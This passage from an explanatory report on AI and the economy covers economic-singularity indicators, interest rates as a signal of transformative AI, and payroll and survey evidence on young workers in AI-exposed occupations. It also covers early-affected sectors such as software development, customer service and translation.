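- a growing share of information technology in the capital stock;
- more productivity growth that official accounts miss.

Nordhaus tested for an economic singularity and concluded that it wasn't near. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now follows his tests for productivity, capital's share and information capital, along with measures of its own such as energy use. It drops his other three tests, two because they are hard to measure and the third because automation could push capital per unit of output either up or down.

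As of 1 July 2026, the lab rated six of its twelve indicators neutral, including output, productivity and energy consumption. It rated real interest rates, electricity generation and two measures of computing and software capital as mild evidence of transformation. It rated capital's share of income and the share of software and research in companies' assets as strong evidence. The lab sees no decisive evidence of transformation.

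The two strong ratings are weaker evidence than they sound. The lab simulates how each indicator would vary if it had stayed flat at its 2010 level, then calls the evidence mild if the latest value is in the top 20% of simulations and strong if it is in the top 5%. An indicator that was already rising long before modern AI can therefore earn a strong rating by continuing to rise. The lab chose this method because it counts a persistent trend as evidence, and it says both strong indicators are simply continuing their historical trends.

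Workers' share of income has the same problem. According to Axios, it fell to a record low of 53% in the second quarter of 2026, but it had been declining for decades. Anthropic's scenarios start from 60% because they define the share differently, so the 53% figure doesn't mean the extreme scenario is under way.

### Can interest rates forecast transformative AI?

Interest rates might move years before growth does, because they depend on what investors expect. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish have formalised the argument. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, so borrowers must offer them a higher return. The standard formula is:

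r = d + θg

Here r is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), d is how impatient people are, g is the growth they expect, and θ is how strongly they prefer steady spending. If d is 1%, θ is 1 and people expect 2% growth, r is 3%. If they then become certain that growth will be 2% for five years and 15% for the next five, average growth is 8.5%, so the ten-year rate should rise to 9.5%. If they think this has only a 10% chance of happening, the rate should rise by about half a point.

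The Stanford lab uses the yield on inflation-protected ten-year US government bonds. It rates the latest reading as mild evidence, because yields are high but not decisively outside their historical range. A rise that small could reflect a one-in-ten chance of explosive growth, but it could also reflect heavy government borrowing or companies raising money for data centres.

The signal is also less reliable than the formula suggests. Investors can't react to progress they don't know about. People who feared a catastrophe might stop saving too, so a high rate wouldn't show whether investors were hopeful or frightened. The size of the expected rise depends on assumptions. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, the return on capital is only 1.8 points higher in 2030 than it would be without AI, partly because Korinek and colleagues assume that investors can supply new capital fairly easily. A calm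 bond market is therefore some evidence that investors don't expect explosive growth soon, but only weak evidence that it won't happen.

### Layoff notices and other warning signs

Company layoff notices give very little early warning. US law generally requires large employers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs, but they don't have to say whether AI is the reason. Only about 2% of firms reported such cuts in the Census Bureau's survey.

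Firms can also shrink without laying anybody off. Korinek and colleagues estimate that about 0.63% of cognitive workers leave their jobs in a normal month, not counting moves straight to another employer. If firms stopped replacing them, cognitive employment would fall by 23% in three and a half years, slightly more than in the extreme scenario, without any firm filing a layoff notice. But people quit less when jobs are scarce, so firms would probably lay off some workers too.

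Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, similarly argues that hiring freezes probably appear before layoffs or pay cuts and are the hardest to see, because nobody records the jobs that employers didn't create. Payroll records broken down by age and occupation may help detect these freezes.

Chen's paper is a stress test of what could go wrong if AI spreads very quickly. In it, AI replaces workers and output rises, but more of the income goes to owners of capital, who spend a smaller share of it than workers do. Demand weakens, and firms under pressure automate further. Chen calls the gap between growth in output and growth in workers' income "Ghost GDP". In Anthropic's extreme scenario, GDP is 32% higher than without AI, while workers' total income is only 0.5% higher. GDP and productivity figures could therefore look excellent while many households cut their spending.

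The paper lists eleven warning signs, each with a result that would count against it. The table shows six.

| Warning sign | What would count against it |
| --- | --- |
| Rising unemployment or stagnant pay in white-collar jobs exposed to AI | Faster pay growth or lower unemployment than in comparable jobs through 2028 |
| Software companies earn less from existing customers | Revenue from existing customers stays above 110% of the previous year's |
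| Money changes hands less often although GDP is growing | The rate stays stable or rises |
| AI capabilities grow quickly | Test scores level off, or under 20% of businesses use AI through 2028 |
| Too few new jobs for displaced workers | Jobs that complement AI absorb workers at historical rates |
| Borrowers with excellent credit in technology hubs miss mortgage payments | They miss no more payments than the national average |

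The list is more useful than a general warning because it states in advance what would disprove each sign. Some of the signs are still ambiguous. Money changed hands 36% less often in 2025 than in 1997, but most of that decline came before generative AI. US business use of AI at the end of 2025 was below the 20% threshold if every firm counts equally, and above it if larger firms count for more.

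Chen ran 2,000 simulations with different assumptions. In the median simulation, new jobs absorbed the displaced workers, and about 14% of the simulations produced a severe shortfall in demand. That percentage depends on the ranges Chen chose for the assumptions, so it isn't a forecast. The latest spending figures show no such shortfall. US consumer spending grew at a rate of 3.8% in the third quarter of 2026.

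### Which readings can tell the cases apart?

The table compares what each indicator would probably show over the next few years if AI spreads slowly, if it spreads fast, and if powerful AI stays inside laboratories.

| Indicator | Slow diffusion | Fast diffusion | Powerful AI stays in laboratories | Cases it can't separate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDP growth | About 2–2.5%, plus data-centre building | Above 5% within a few years | About 2%, plus data-centre building | Slow and laboratory |
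| Productivity growth | Near 2%, perhaps with a dip | Well above 3% for several years, perhaps after a dip | Near 2% | Slow and laboratory, and all three early on |
| Investment in AI equipment | High | High | High | All three |
| Real interest rates | Little change | Rise early if investors expect it | Little change unless investors find out | Slow and laboratory |
| Capital's share of income | Continues its slow rise | Rises by several points | Continues its slow rise | Slow and laboratory |
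| Unemployment | Near normal | 4.6% or more by 2030 | Near normal | Slow and laboratory, and a recession and fast diffusion |
| Layoff notices | Few | Many, or few if firms stop hiring instead | Few | Possibly all three |
| Share of work hours that involve AI | Rises by a point or two a year | Rises by several points a year | Rises by a point or two a year | Slow and laboratory |
| AI companies' revenue | Grows steadily | Grows several-fold each year | Grows much more slowly than their computing power | None, if the data are good |

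The investment boom is the least informative of the strong readings, because companies would buy chips in all three cases. The interest rate and capital share readings are also compatible with all three. Productivity growth of 2.1% over the year is some evidence that AI has not yet spread deeply, but because of the J-curve it is much weaker evidence about 2028. AI companies' revenue growth suggests fast diffusion, though heavy users may account for much of it.

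Almost every official statistic would look the same if AI were diffusing slowly as it would if the most powerful AI stayed in laboratories. Telling these cases apart would require knowing how much of their AI research AI companies have automated, and how they divide their computing power between customers and their own research. Investment figures from the Bureau of Economic Analysis count a chip the same way whether it is used to serve customers or to train the next model.

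## What has happened in the jobs most exposed to AI?

Fewer young Americans now work in the jobs most exposed to AI than did in late 2022, while the number of older workers in those jobs has held up. Employers have mostly hired fewer beginners rather than dismissed staff, and there is no sign of an AI shock in total employment. Studies have found similar patterns in Denmark and France. Researchers disagree about how large the US decline is and how much of it AI caused.

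### What do the payroll records show?

The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from ADP, a company that runs the payroll for employers of more than 26 million US workers. The paper covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month from January 2021 to June 2026. It first appeared in August 2025, and this revision followed a year later. The title compares young workers to the canaries that warned miners of poisonous gas.

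They kept only firms that appear in the records throughout, so that ADP gaining or losing a customer wouldn't look like a change in jobs. They then sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, using a scale that gives a task 1 if a language model alone could double a worker's speed on it, 0.5 if it would need extra software, and 0 otherwise.

Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed of five groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. At the start, 57% of the young workers were in those two groups. The table shows these changes per 1,000 young workers in the sample.

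| Workers aged 22–25 | November 2022 | June 2026 | June 2026 if all jobs had grown by 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two most exposed groups | 570 | 507 | 627 |
| Other three groups | 430 | 473 | 473 |
| Total | 1,000 | 980 | 1,100 |

The study finds that employment in the exposed jobs is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other jobs (507 rather than 627). Of those 120 missing jobs, 63 existed in 2022 and have since disappeared, and the other 57 would have been added if employment had kept pace, so the 19% figure doesn't mean that a fifth of these jobs disappeared.

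Earlier versions of the study reported gaps of 13% and then 16%, but they used a different calculation that adjusted for changes at each firm. On the current measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. It widened by about 0.5 points a month until then and by about 0.4 points a month over the next eleven months, so it has grown steadily without speeding up.

Older workers show no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10% in the two most exposed groups. Total employment grew by about 6% across the sample and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that AI hasn't caused widespread job losses.

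Young workers hold too few jobs to change the totals much. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), people aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of the jobs in a similar ADP sample in November 2022. At that share, the 120 missing jobs per 1,000 young workers amount to less than 1% of all jobs.

### Why did the number of young workers fall?

The gap comes from employers hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs. Since 2022, US employers have hired fewer people and also lost fewer, at every age and level of exposure. The rate at which young people leave exposed jobs has fallen at least as much as it has in the least exposed jobs. It should have risen if firms were replacing their young staff with AI.

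Layoff notices would miss this kind of change completely. It also falls on young people, who do much of the adjusting when technology changes.

Employment growth also differs by the kind of AI use. Anthropic classifies conversations with its Claude models by whether people hand a task over to the AI (automated use) or work on it together (collaborative use), and Brynjolfsson and colleagues matched this data to occupations. Where automated use was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between occupations), employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds was about 10 percentage points lower. Collaborative use had no clear link with young workers' employment growth, but was associated with growth about 2 points faster for workers aged 41 to 49.

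They suggest that AI substitutes well for codified knowledge, learned from textbooks and manuals, and helps people who have the tacit knowledge that comes with practice. For example, a new accountant knows the rules, while an experienced one also knows which client's figures to distrust. The idea is plausible, but the evidence that AI substitutes for codified knowledge is thin. Young people's jobs grew more slowly in occupations that rely on it, but the pattern is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation.

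Pay has barely responded to AI. Base pay followed similar trends in more and less exposed jobs, for both young and older workers. But the payroll data leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, which matter most in the well-paid office jobs where exposure is highest.

### What doubts do the authors raise?

Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT. During the pandemic, young people's employment held up much better in exposed jobs. Relative to the least exposed jobs, it rose by about 13 percentage points between 2018–19 and mid-2020, and it has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the pandemic gain, which was gone by about November 2022. The decline then continued for another three and a half years, which is one of the best arguments that it is more than a return to normal.

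Education weakens the result more than any other factor tested. The gap for young workers between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations is about 18 points, and adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves it to about 9. In a sample of firms that starts in 2021 instead of 2018, the gap falls from 19 points to 6, and the remaining 6 could be due to chance.

Which figure is more accurate depends on why graduates are doing badly. If pandemic schooling left them less prepared, employers would have hired fewer of them even without AI, and the smaller figure is closer to the truth. If AI is good at what colleges teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect, and the larger figure is closer. Poor schooling is unlikely to explain everything, because even among occupations with few graduates, the exposed ones did worse than the others.

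The gap is also much smaller in national surveys. In the government's large American Community Survey, the most exposed young workers fell behind by only about 2 points between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13 in the payroll records. The gap is similar in both sources for professional, information and financial services, at 21 points in the survey and 23 in the payroll records. But in education, health and public administration, young people's employment in exposed jobs grew about 25 points faster than in the least exposed jobs according to the survey, and 7 points slower according to the payroll records.

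So some young people who would once have joined a bank may now be taking office jobs in hospitals and local government, at employers outside the payroll sample. Part of the discrepancy may also come from a change the Census Bureau made in 2024 to how it weights the survey's answers. Neither source is ideal for early warning. Payroll records arrive within weeks but don't represent the whole country, while the surveys represent it but are slow, or too small to reveal much about young people in particular occupations.

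In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the revision, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) add that estimates adjusting for each firm's overall hiring became more sensitive to technical choices after they improved their data. They don't regard their paper, or any single study, as definitive.

### Could interest rates or remote work explain it?

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Higher rates make borrowing more expensive, and firms often respond by hiring less.

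*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) uses monthly US unemployment insurance claims from January 2015 to October 2025 to estimate the chance that a worker in each major group of occupations would be claiming. Workers in exposed occupations are usually 20% to 80% less likely to be claiming, but this advantage started to shrink in early 2022 and disappeared in some quarters from 2023 onwards. The risk in exposed jobs rose before ChatGPT's release and then levelled off.

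The shrinking advantage closely followed the Fed's interest rate. ChatGPT's release seemed to have a large and statistically significant effect when Frank and colleagues left interest rates out of their analysis, but once they included them, AI exposure explained almost nothing about what happened after the release.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, reply that the occupations most exposed to AI are, on average, less sensitive to interest rates than others. Builders' jobs, for example, are very sensitive to rates, but AI can do little of their work. In the August revision, adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity left the 18-point gap unchanged. The gap also kept widening after rates began to fall.

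The reply isn't conclusive. Its measure of sensitivity comes from pre-2020 data and mainly reflects industries that make goods, so it may understate how much the 2022 increases hurt office employers. It also doesn't distinguish between younger and older workers.

The two sides partly measure different things. Unemployment claims come from people who have lost a job, and graduates who have not yet been hired usually can't claim. But Frank and colleagues also examined 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles and found that graduates from 2021 onwards entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes, and that the gaps opened before ChatGPT's release. That timing is harder to reconcile with AI as the main cause.

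Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that other forces probably contributed to the earlier part of the decline. When they adjust for changes in each firm's total employment, the decline becomes clear only in 2024. Interest rates therefore seem a good explanation for some of the divergence up to 2023 but a poor one for the widening since. The LinkedIn data end in December 2024, so they don't cover the most recent widening.

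Remote work is another possible cause of the decline in junior hiring in exposed jobs, since beginners may be harder to train when their colleagues are at home. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that remote work explains the decline. But adjusting for it reduces the gap in the payroll records only from 18 points to 15. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted fewer young hires. The results probably differ because Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and job adverts rather than payroll records.

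### What do other studies find?

Studies of the whole labour market have found little change. The Yale Budget Lab compared how fast the mix of occupations had changed since November 2022 with how fast it changed after computers and the internet arrived. It concluded that generative AI hadn't disrupted the labour market, according to CFO Brew's *AI's changes to the labor market may be slow in coming* (2025). A later Yale report, quoted in Fortune (2026), describes a picture that "largely reflects stability, not major disruption at an economy-wide level". Another Yale study adjusted for differences between exposed and other occupations and still found no link between exposure and total employment.

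These results agree with the payroll study's finding that AI hasn't caused widespread job losses. But the mix of occupations across the whole workforce is a poor test of what is happening to beginners, because young people in the two most exposed groups held only about 4% of all jobs in the ADP sample.

In a March 2026 report, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic looked for a rise in unemployment. They scored each occupation's exposure to AI by how much of its work people actually do with Claude, giving automated use more weight. Actual use was far below what AI could do. In computing and mathematical occupations, a language model could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, but use of Claude covered only 33%.

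They then compared the most exposed quarter of workers to the 30% who had no exposure, using the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey of households. The difference in unemployment between the two groups had barely changed since ChatGPT's release, and they would have detected a change of about one percentage point. But people aged 22 to 25 were 14% less likely than in 2022 to start a job in an exposed occupation, though this result is only just statistically significant. Workers over 25 showed no such drop. Some of the young people may have stayed in other jobs or gone back to study, which is one reason hiring can fall without unemployment rising.

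SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, estimates that unemployment among new US graduates was 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* argues that AI is unlikely to be the reason, because unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees. This is weak evidence against an AI effect, since the payroll gap also appears in occupations with few graduates, such as clerical work.

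*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) provides a better test because it covers June to August 2026, when a new class of graduates was looking for work and AI use was much more common. Recent graduates' unemployment hadn't risen significantly compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but had stopped looking added nearly two percentage points to the rate but didn't change the conclusion.

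Results from government payroll records are closer to ADP's. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, used records that match employers to their employees to compare industries within each state. Employment of people aged 22 to 24 in the most exposed fifth of industries fell by 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mostly because firms hired less, and stayed stable in less exposed industries. The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because the number of young employees had shrunk. For example, a firm with 100 young employees that hires 40 a year has a hiring rate of 40%. If it shrinks to 88 and hires 35, the rate is still about 40%.

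Tucker also finds signs that some of the trends began with the pandemic, and estimates that interest rates could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline by mid-2025. These records cover far more employers than ADP's sample, but they group people by industry, so a receptionist at a software company counts as highly exposed, just as a programmer there does.

#### Do firms that use AI hire fewer beginners?

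*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) identifies which employers were adopting AI. It links a late-2024 survey of about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations, at 7,000 workplaces, to official records of pay, hours and jobs through December 2024. The number of young people in exposed jobs also fell in Denmark, but the share of beginners changed no differently at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that didn't.

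The estimate is precise enough to rule out a fall of more than a third of a percentage point in the beginners' share at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. These were about 43% of all workplaces, so encouraging chatbots could have lowered the overall share by at most 0.14 points, less than a quarter of the actual fall of about 0.6 points.

Chatbots hadn't changed pay or hours by more than 2% either. Instead, work changed within firms, as employees took on new tasks, such as checking AI output, and 85% of users spent the time they saved on other parts of their job. In *Generative AI*, written for France's central bank, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report something similar in France. Permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations, but total employment is no different at firms that use AI intensively than at other firms.

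In a US study, Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger reached a different conclusion. Using résumés and job adverts, they found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI, compared with firms that didn't. But they inferred adoption from adverts for staff with AI skills, and many firms use chatbots without hiring anyone to work on them.

The table compares the main studies. Their data end at different times, which matters for a technology that is spreading.

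| Study | Who it compares | Dates | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Young US workers in more and less exposed occupations | Data to June 2026 | 19% shortfall in exposed jobs |
| Tucker | Young US workers in more and less exposed industries | Data to mid-2025 | 12% fall in the most exposed industries |
| Anthropic | US workers in the most exposed and unexposed occupations | Report from March 2026 | No clear rise in unemployment, slower hiring of the young |
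| Fairlie and Wu | Recent US graduates and other workers | Data to August 2026 | No significant rise in unemployment |
| Frank and colleagues | US unemployment claims by occupation | Data to October 2025 | Risk in exposed jobs rose before ChatGPT |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish workplaces that do and don't encourage chatbots | Data to December 2024 | No difference in jobs for beginners |

### Why can't exposure alone show that AI is the cause?

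Comparing occupations by exposure measures a gap, and several things can produce the same gap. In symbols:

G = (A1 - A0) + (X1 - X0)

G is the gap in job growth between exposed jobs and other jobs. A1 is AI's effect on exposed jobs, and A0 is its effect on the others. X1 and X0 are the corresponding effects of everything else that changed over the same period.

In the payroll records, G is about -21 percentage points, the difference between an 11% fall in exposed jobs and 10% growth in the others. If AI didn't affect the other jobs, and other causes account for 10 points of this gap, AI's effect on exposed jobs was -11 points. If other causes account for all 21 points, AI had no effect. The records can't be used to tell which case is true, because they show only G.

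Exposed jobs also differ from other jobs in ways besides AI exposure. They are mostly office jobs, and they more often require a degree and can more often be done from home. Any gap between their outcomes and those of jobs like nursing or construction therefore includes the effects of anything else that hits the two groups differently. Simple pay comparisons can also mislead. In Denmark, chatbot users whose employers encouraged them to use the tools earned about 9% more than similar workers, but they had already earned that much more before ChatGPT existed.

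AI may also affect employment in the other jobs, which would distort the gap between the two groups. Suppose there are 100 exposed jobs and 100 others, and AI leads firms to employ ten fewer people in the exposed jobs. If all ten find work in the others, the gap is 20 points, although only ten people have moved and nobody is out of work. The payroll records show little sign of this so far, since young people's employment in less exposed jobs grew about as fast as older people's.

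The starting date is also uncertain. Frank and colleagues call ChatGPT's release a faulty natural experiment because AI was improving before it and has improved faster since, and employers hire according to what they expect AI to do. A firm might stop recruiting junior analysts in 2023 because of what it thinks AI will do in 2026.

Such expectations also weaken the Danish comparison. If they lead employers to hold back on hiring whether or not they use AI, comparing adopters with non-adopters would show no difference. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge this problem but think the effect on non-adopters has been small, partly because exposed occupations kept a stable share of Danish jobs and pay. Employers' own explanations don't help much, because some blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, which critics call "AI washing".

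#### The case for AI

The best evidence that AI caused the declines is that younger workers have fared worse than older workers in the same occupations. A general fall in demand for software or bookkeeping should have hurt experienced staff too. The declines are also largest where people use AI to automate tasks. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 19% in the states that use Claude most and fell least in the states that use it least, although the two groups of states differ in many other ways.

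However, a hiring slump would hit young workers hardest, whatever its cause. About a quarter of workers aged 22 to 25 turn 26 each year, so the group shrinks quickly unless new people join. Older groups also lose people to ageing, but younger colleagues who age into the group replace many of them. The effect on young workers is especially strong in exposed jobs, because more of these jobs require a degree and so recruit people at 22 or later, while many people in less exposed jobs started as teenagers.

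Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that firms have cut hiring of young people in exposed jobs below the level needed to replace those who leave, but haven't done so for other groups. They also find a similar gap in jobs that don't need a degree, and among people aged 18 to 21. This makes it less likely that a general slump is the whole explanation, though it could still be part of it.

In the sample of firms that starts in 2021, workers aged 26 to 30 in the most exposed fifth of occupations have fallen about 7 points behind those in the least exposed fifth, although the gap nearly disappears after adjusting for education. Firms that hired fewer 23-year-olds in 2023 will have fewer 27-year-olds in 2027, so a gap that moves up the age range won't by itself show that AI has started to replace experienced workers. It would be a much clearer sign if experienced people began losing exposed jobs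 at a higher rate without a recession.

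## Do the first sectors to adopt AI show what will happen elsewhere?

The first sectors to adopt AI are good evidence of what it does to similar work, but none is a reliable guide to the whole economy. Translators and online freelancers were affected early and have lost a lot of work. Software developers use AI more than almost anyone, yet there are more of them in the United States than ever.

A canary sector is a sector or group of workers that AI affects early and that people watch as a sign of what may happen elsewhere. To be useful, it has to pass three tests:

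- It must react early, before AI affects most other workers.
- It must react to the same cause. A sector that shrinks because interest rates rose is no guide to AI.
- It must leave enough time for everyone else to respond.

Canaries gave coal miners a useful warning for three reasons. They collapsed before the miners did, they were reacting to the same gas, and they left the miners a few minutes to get out.

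The table gives US figures from three Bureau of Labor Statistics profiles: *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, *Customer Service Representatives*, and *Interpreters and Translators*.

| Occupation | Jobs, 2025 | Median pay, May 2025 | Projected change in jobs, 2025–35 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software developers | 1,717,800 | $135,980 | +10% |
| Customer service representatives | 2,666,000 | $44,770 | -5% |
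| Interpreters and translators | 73,900 | $60,170 | +2% |
| All occupations | – | $50,980 | +3% |

### Software development

Software is clearly among the first sectors to react to AI. Crane and Soto, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, note in *AI and Coder Employment* (2026) that computer and mathematical work accounted for more than a third of the questions people asked Claude in early 2025, although only 3.4% of US workers have such jobs. They expect any effect of AI on jobs to appear first among coders.

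Crane and Soto define coders as people in the occupations where programming matters most, about 3.7% of US workers. The number of coders grew by about 4.9% a year before ChatGPT came out and by about 1% a year afterwards. Some of that slowdown came from slower growth in the industries that employ coders. To remove this effect, Crane and Soto calculated how many coders there would be if each industry had kept the same share of coders on its staff. After this adjustment, growth was still about 3 percentage points a year slower than before. Over a little more than three years, that adds up to roughly half a million fewer jobs than if the earlier trend had continued.

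*Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* (Bessen, 2026) emphasises that the number of software developers is still rising. It reached a record 2.5 million in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT came out. Output per developer grew by 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025, up from 3.9% a year over the previous two decades. But software output has grown by about 9.3% a year, so firms have needed about 3% more developers each year.

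These findings conflict less than they seem to. Crane and Soto's group includes "computer programmers", a job title that has been declining for decades, so some of the growth in developers may come from people changing titles. The official count of developers is lower than Bessen's and grew by only 1.4% between 2024 and 2025. The Bureau has also lowered its forecast. O*NET's *National Employment Trends* still shows the previous one, which was 16% growth from 2024 to 2034.

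Developers' average salary was about $148,000 in 2025, slightly more than in 2021, according to *The data does not show mass unemployment* (Lemire, 2026).

Job adverts have partly recovered too. According to Hiring Lab, the job site Indeed's research arm, US adverts for software developers rose by almost 15% between February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent Claude Code, and mid-2026, while adverts for all jobs fell by 7%. But software adverts were still 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level, and senior roles accounted for 71% of the increase over the last year. The large share of senior roles fits the 19% gap for young workers in exposed jobs.

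Software does less well on the other two tests. AI's effect on software jobs, as on other exposed jobs, is hard to separate from the effects of pandemic hiring and higher interest rates. Software may also give other sectors little warning. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) found that businesses building on Claude already used it heavily for office and administrative work as well as coding, and that they handed tasks over to the AI in 77% of their use.

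### Customer service

US customer service employment fell by 130,180, or 4.8%, in the year to May 2025, according to the Daily Herald's *US is starting to see heavy job losses*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects a loss of 141,800 jobs, only slightly more, over the whole decade to 2035. If employment kept falling by 4.8% a year, it would be down 39% by 2035.

Forrester's *How AI Impacts The Customer Service Job Market* reports that salary growth has stalled since May 2025 and that job adverts are about 10% below their pre-pandemic level.

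AI is a plausible cause. *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a 2023 study in which an AI assistant raised the hourly productivity of more than 5,000 support staff by an average of 14%. A firm with that gain would need 12% fewer hours of work to handle the same number of enquiries. The software company Salesforce said in September 2025 that it had cut 4,000 customer service jobs.

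Self-service websites and apps were already reducing customer service work, and firms can also move it abroad. Call-centre employment in the Philippines rose every year from 2016 to 2025 and nearly doubled, to 2 million. The economist Torsten Slok takes this as a sign that AI makes customer service cheaper, so firms buy more of it. Another economist, Emma Harrington, suggests that AI makes it easier to trade work between countries that speak different languages. Some of the decline in American customer service work may therefore be due to offshoring, which AI may have encouraged.

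The Philippine figures are weak evidence that AI is harmless, because most of that growth came before firms had good AI agents. Slok also cites falling unemployment in the Philippines and India since 2021, but the pandemic had made unemployment unusually high then. Filipino call-centre workers earn about $243 to $1,948 a month, compared with an average of about $2,866 in the United States, so AI probably has to become cheaper before it replaces the Filipino workers. A fall in Philippine employment would be much clearer evidence that AI is replacing workers than a fall in American employment, because offshoring from the United States couldn't explain it.

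### Translation and online freelance work

AI affected translators' jobs long before ChatGPT. Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after 2010, when Google Translate became available as an app, and found that translator employment did worse where people used Google Translate more. The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* reports that growth in the number of US translators became very slow around 2010. Their share of all US jobs is now almost 20% below its peak, and most of that drop came in the last five years.

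Translators lost work, and the work that remained got worse. Many agencies now produce a machine translation and pay a freelancer to correct it. One agency paid a Czech subtitle translator $5 per minute of video to translate from scratch, then $1.50 per minute to correct a machine translation. To earn as much per hour, the translator would have to work more than three times as fast. But another translator described careful checking as "two or three times harder than pure translation work". Some experienced translators refuse such jobs, and less skilled people take them.

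*Quebec Translators in the Age of AI* (Bowker and Rodrigues, 2026) found a similar shift towards correcting machine translations. Of 197 translators who answered a question about leaving the profession because of AI, 29% said they were thinking about it. Of the 48 who were able to supervise students, almost half were less willing than before or no longer willing to do so. These figures could be too high, because people worried about AI may have been more likely to answer. Still, they suggest that a profession can lose its training system before it loses most of its jobs.

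Official statistics show little of this. The Bureau projects slight growth and reports median pay above the national median, but it counts interpreters together with translators, and its pay figures leave out the 28% who are self-employed.

Signs of change appeared sooner on online freelance platforms. New translation projects on the main platforms fell by almost 50% in the two years after ChatGPT's release, according to the Financial Times. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) describes a study in which adverts for writing and coding work that AI could automate fell by 21% compared with more manual work, and adverts for image creation fell by 17%. The comparison with manual work helps rule out a general slump in freelancing as the cause, since a slump would affect both kinds of work.

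Estimates for individual freelancers are smaller. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that writers in exposed occupations got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5% less after ChatGPT's release. One reason may be that some freelancers quit. If 100 freelancers share 100 jobs a month, and then the number of jobs falls to 80 and 15 freelancers leave, total jobs fall by 20% but those who remain get only 6% fewer each. A survey of active freelancers would miss most of the loss.

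AI affects freelance work early because clients can stop buying it without dismissing anyone, and because it often comes in small, well-defined pieces. For the same reasons, freelance work is a poor guide to what will happen to permanent jobs. A client who writes a product description with a chatbot no longer needs a freelance writer, but may still need a marketing manager. The effects also vary among freelancers on the same platform. Web developers' average earnings rose after ChatGPT's release. In work that AI complements, such as machine learning programming, demand rose for skilled freelancers and fell for novices.

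### Is software a special case?

Software may be a poor guide to other sectors because it suits AI unusually well. Most of what a coding agent needs is already in digital files. It can run a program and automated tests to see whether its code works, and if a change breaks something, a developer can usually restore the previous version. By contrast, an insurance firm that pays the wrong person may struggle to get the money back. Appel and colleagues found that the need to supply the right context limits complex uses of AI, and that some firms may have to modernise their data before they can use AI in these ways.

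Developers also build the AI tools, so they can fix problems they notice in their own work, whereas a claims handler has to explain the problem to somebody else. Leicht adds that agents for standardised computer work, such as software engineering, are the central research priority of the leading AI companies. AI's abilities improve at different speeds in different fields, so a large lead in software doesn't mean other work will follow at a fixed interval.

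But software could still be a good guide because it is a way of automating other work. Suppose ten people in an accounts department match invoices with orders. A developer with a coding agent might take a week to write a program that does most of the matching, when previously it would have taken months and cost too much. The firm would then need more software and fewer accounts staff. Developers' jobs would grow while other office jobs disappeared, so strong demand for developers wouldn't show that other workers were safe.

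Crane and Soto mention this possibility but leave it out of their estimates, because they expect large-scale automation to take time to develop. A growing number of programs that replace office procedures would be a better warning than a falling number of developers, but job statistics don't count those programs.

### Licences, physical work and costly mistakes

Some sectors will probably react later than software, so evidence from software gives them more time to adapt. Customer service staff who give information about finance or insurance may need a state licence, and most states require certification for court interpreters. A mistake in court interpreting is much more serious than a bad subtitle because it can send the wrong person to prison. AI can therefore reach some workers in an occupation much later than others. The workers it reaches first can provide an early warning, but the official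 category for interpreters and translators is too broad to show it well.

Physical work is also slower to change. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab found that employment fell among young developers and customer service workers but rose among young home health aides.

Radiology shows how wrong a forecast based on tasks can be. About ten years ago the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton predicted that radiology would no longer need people. Rogelberg reports that the number of US radiologists has since grown by 10%, and that hospitals are short of them. The example is only partly reassuring, because AI has improved enormously since the prediction, which could still come true later than Hinton expected.

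### When does automation add jobs?

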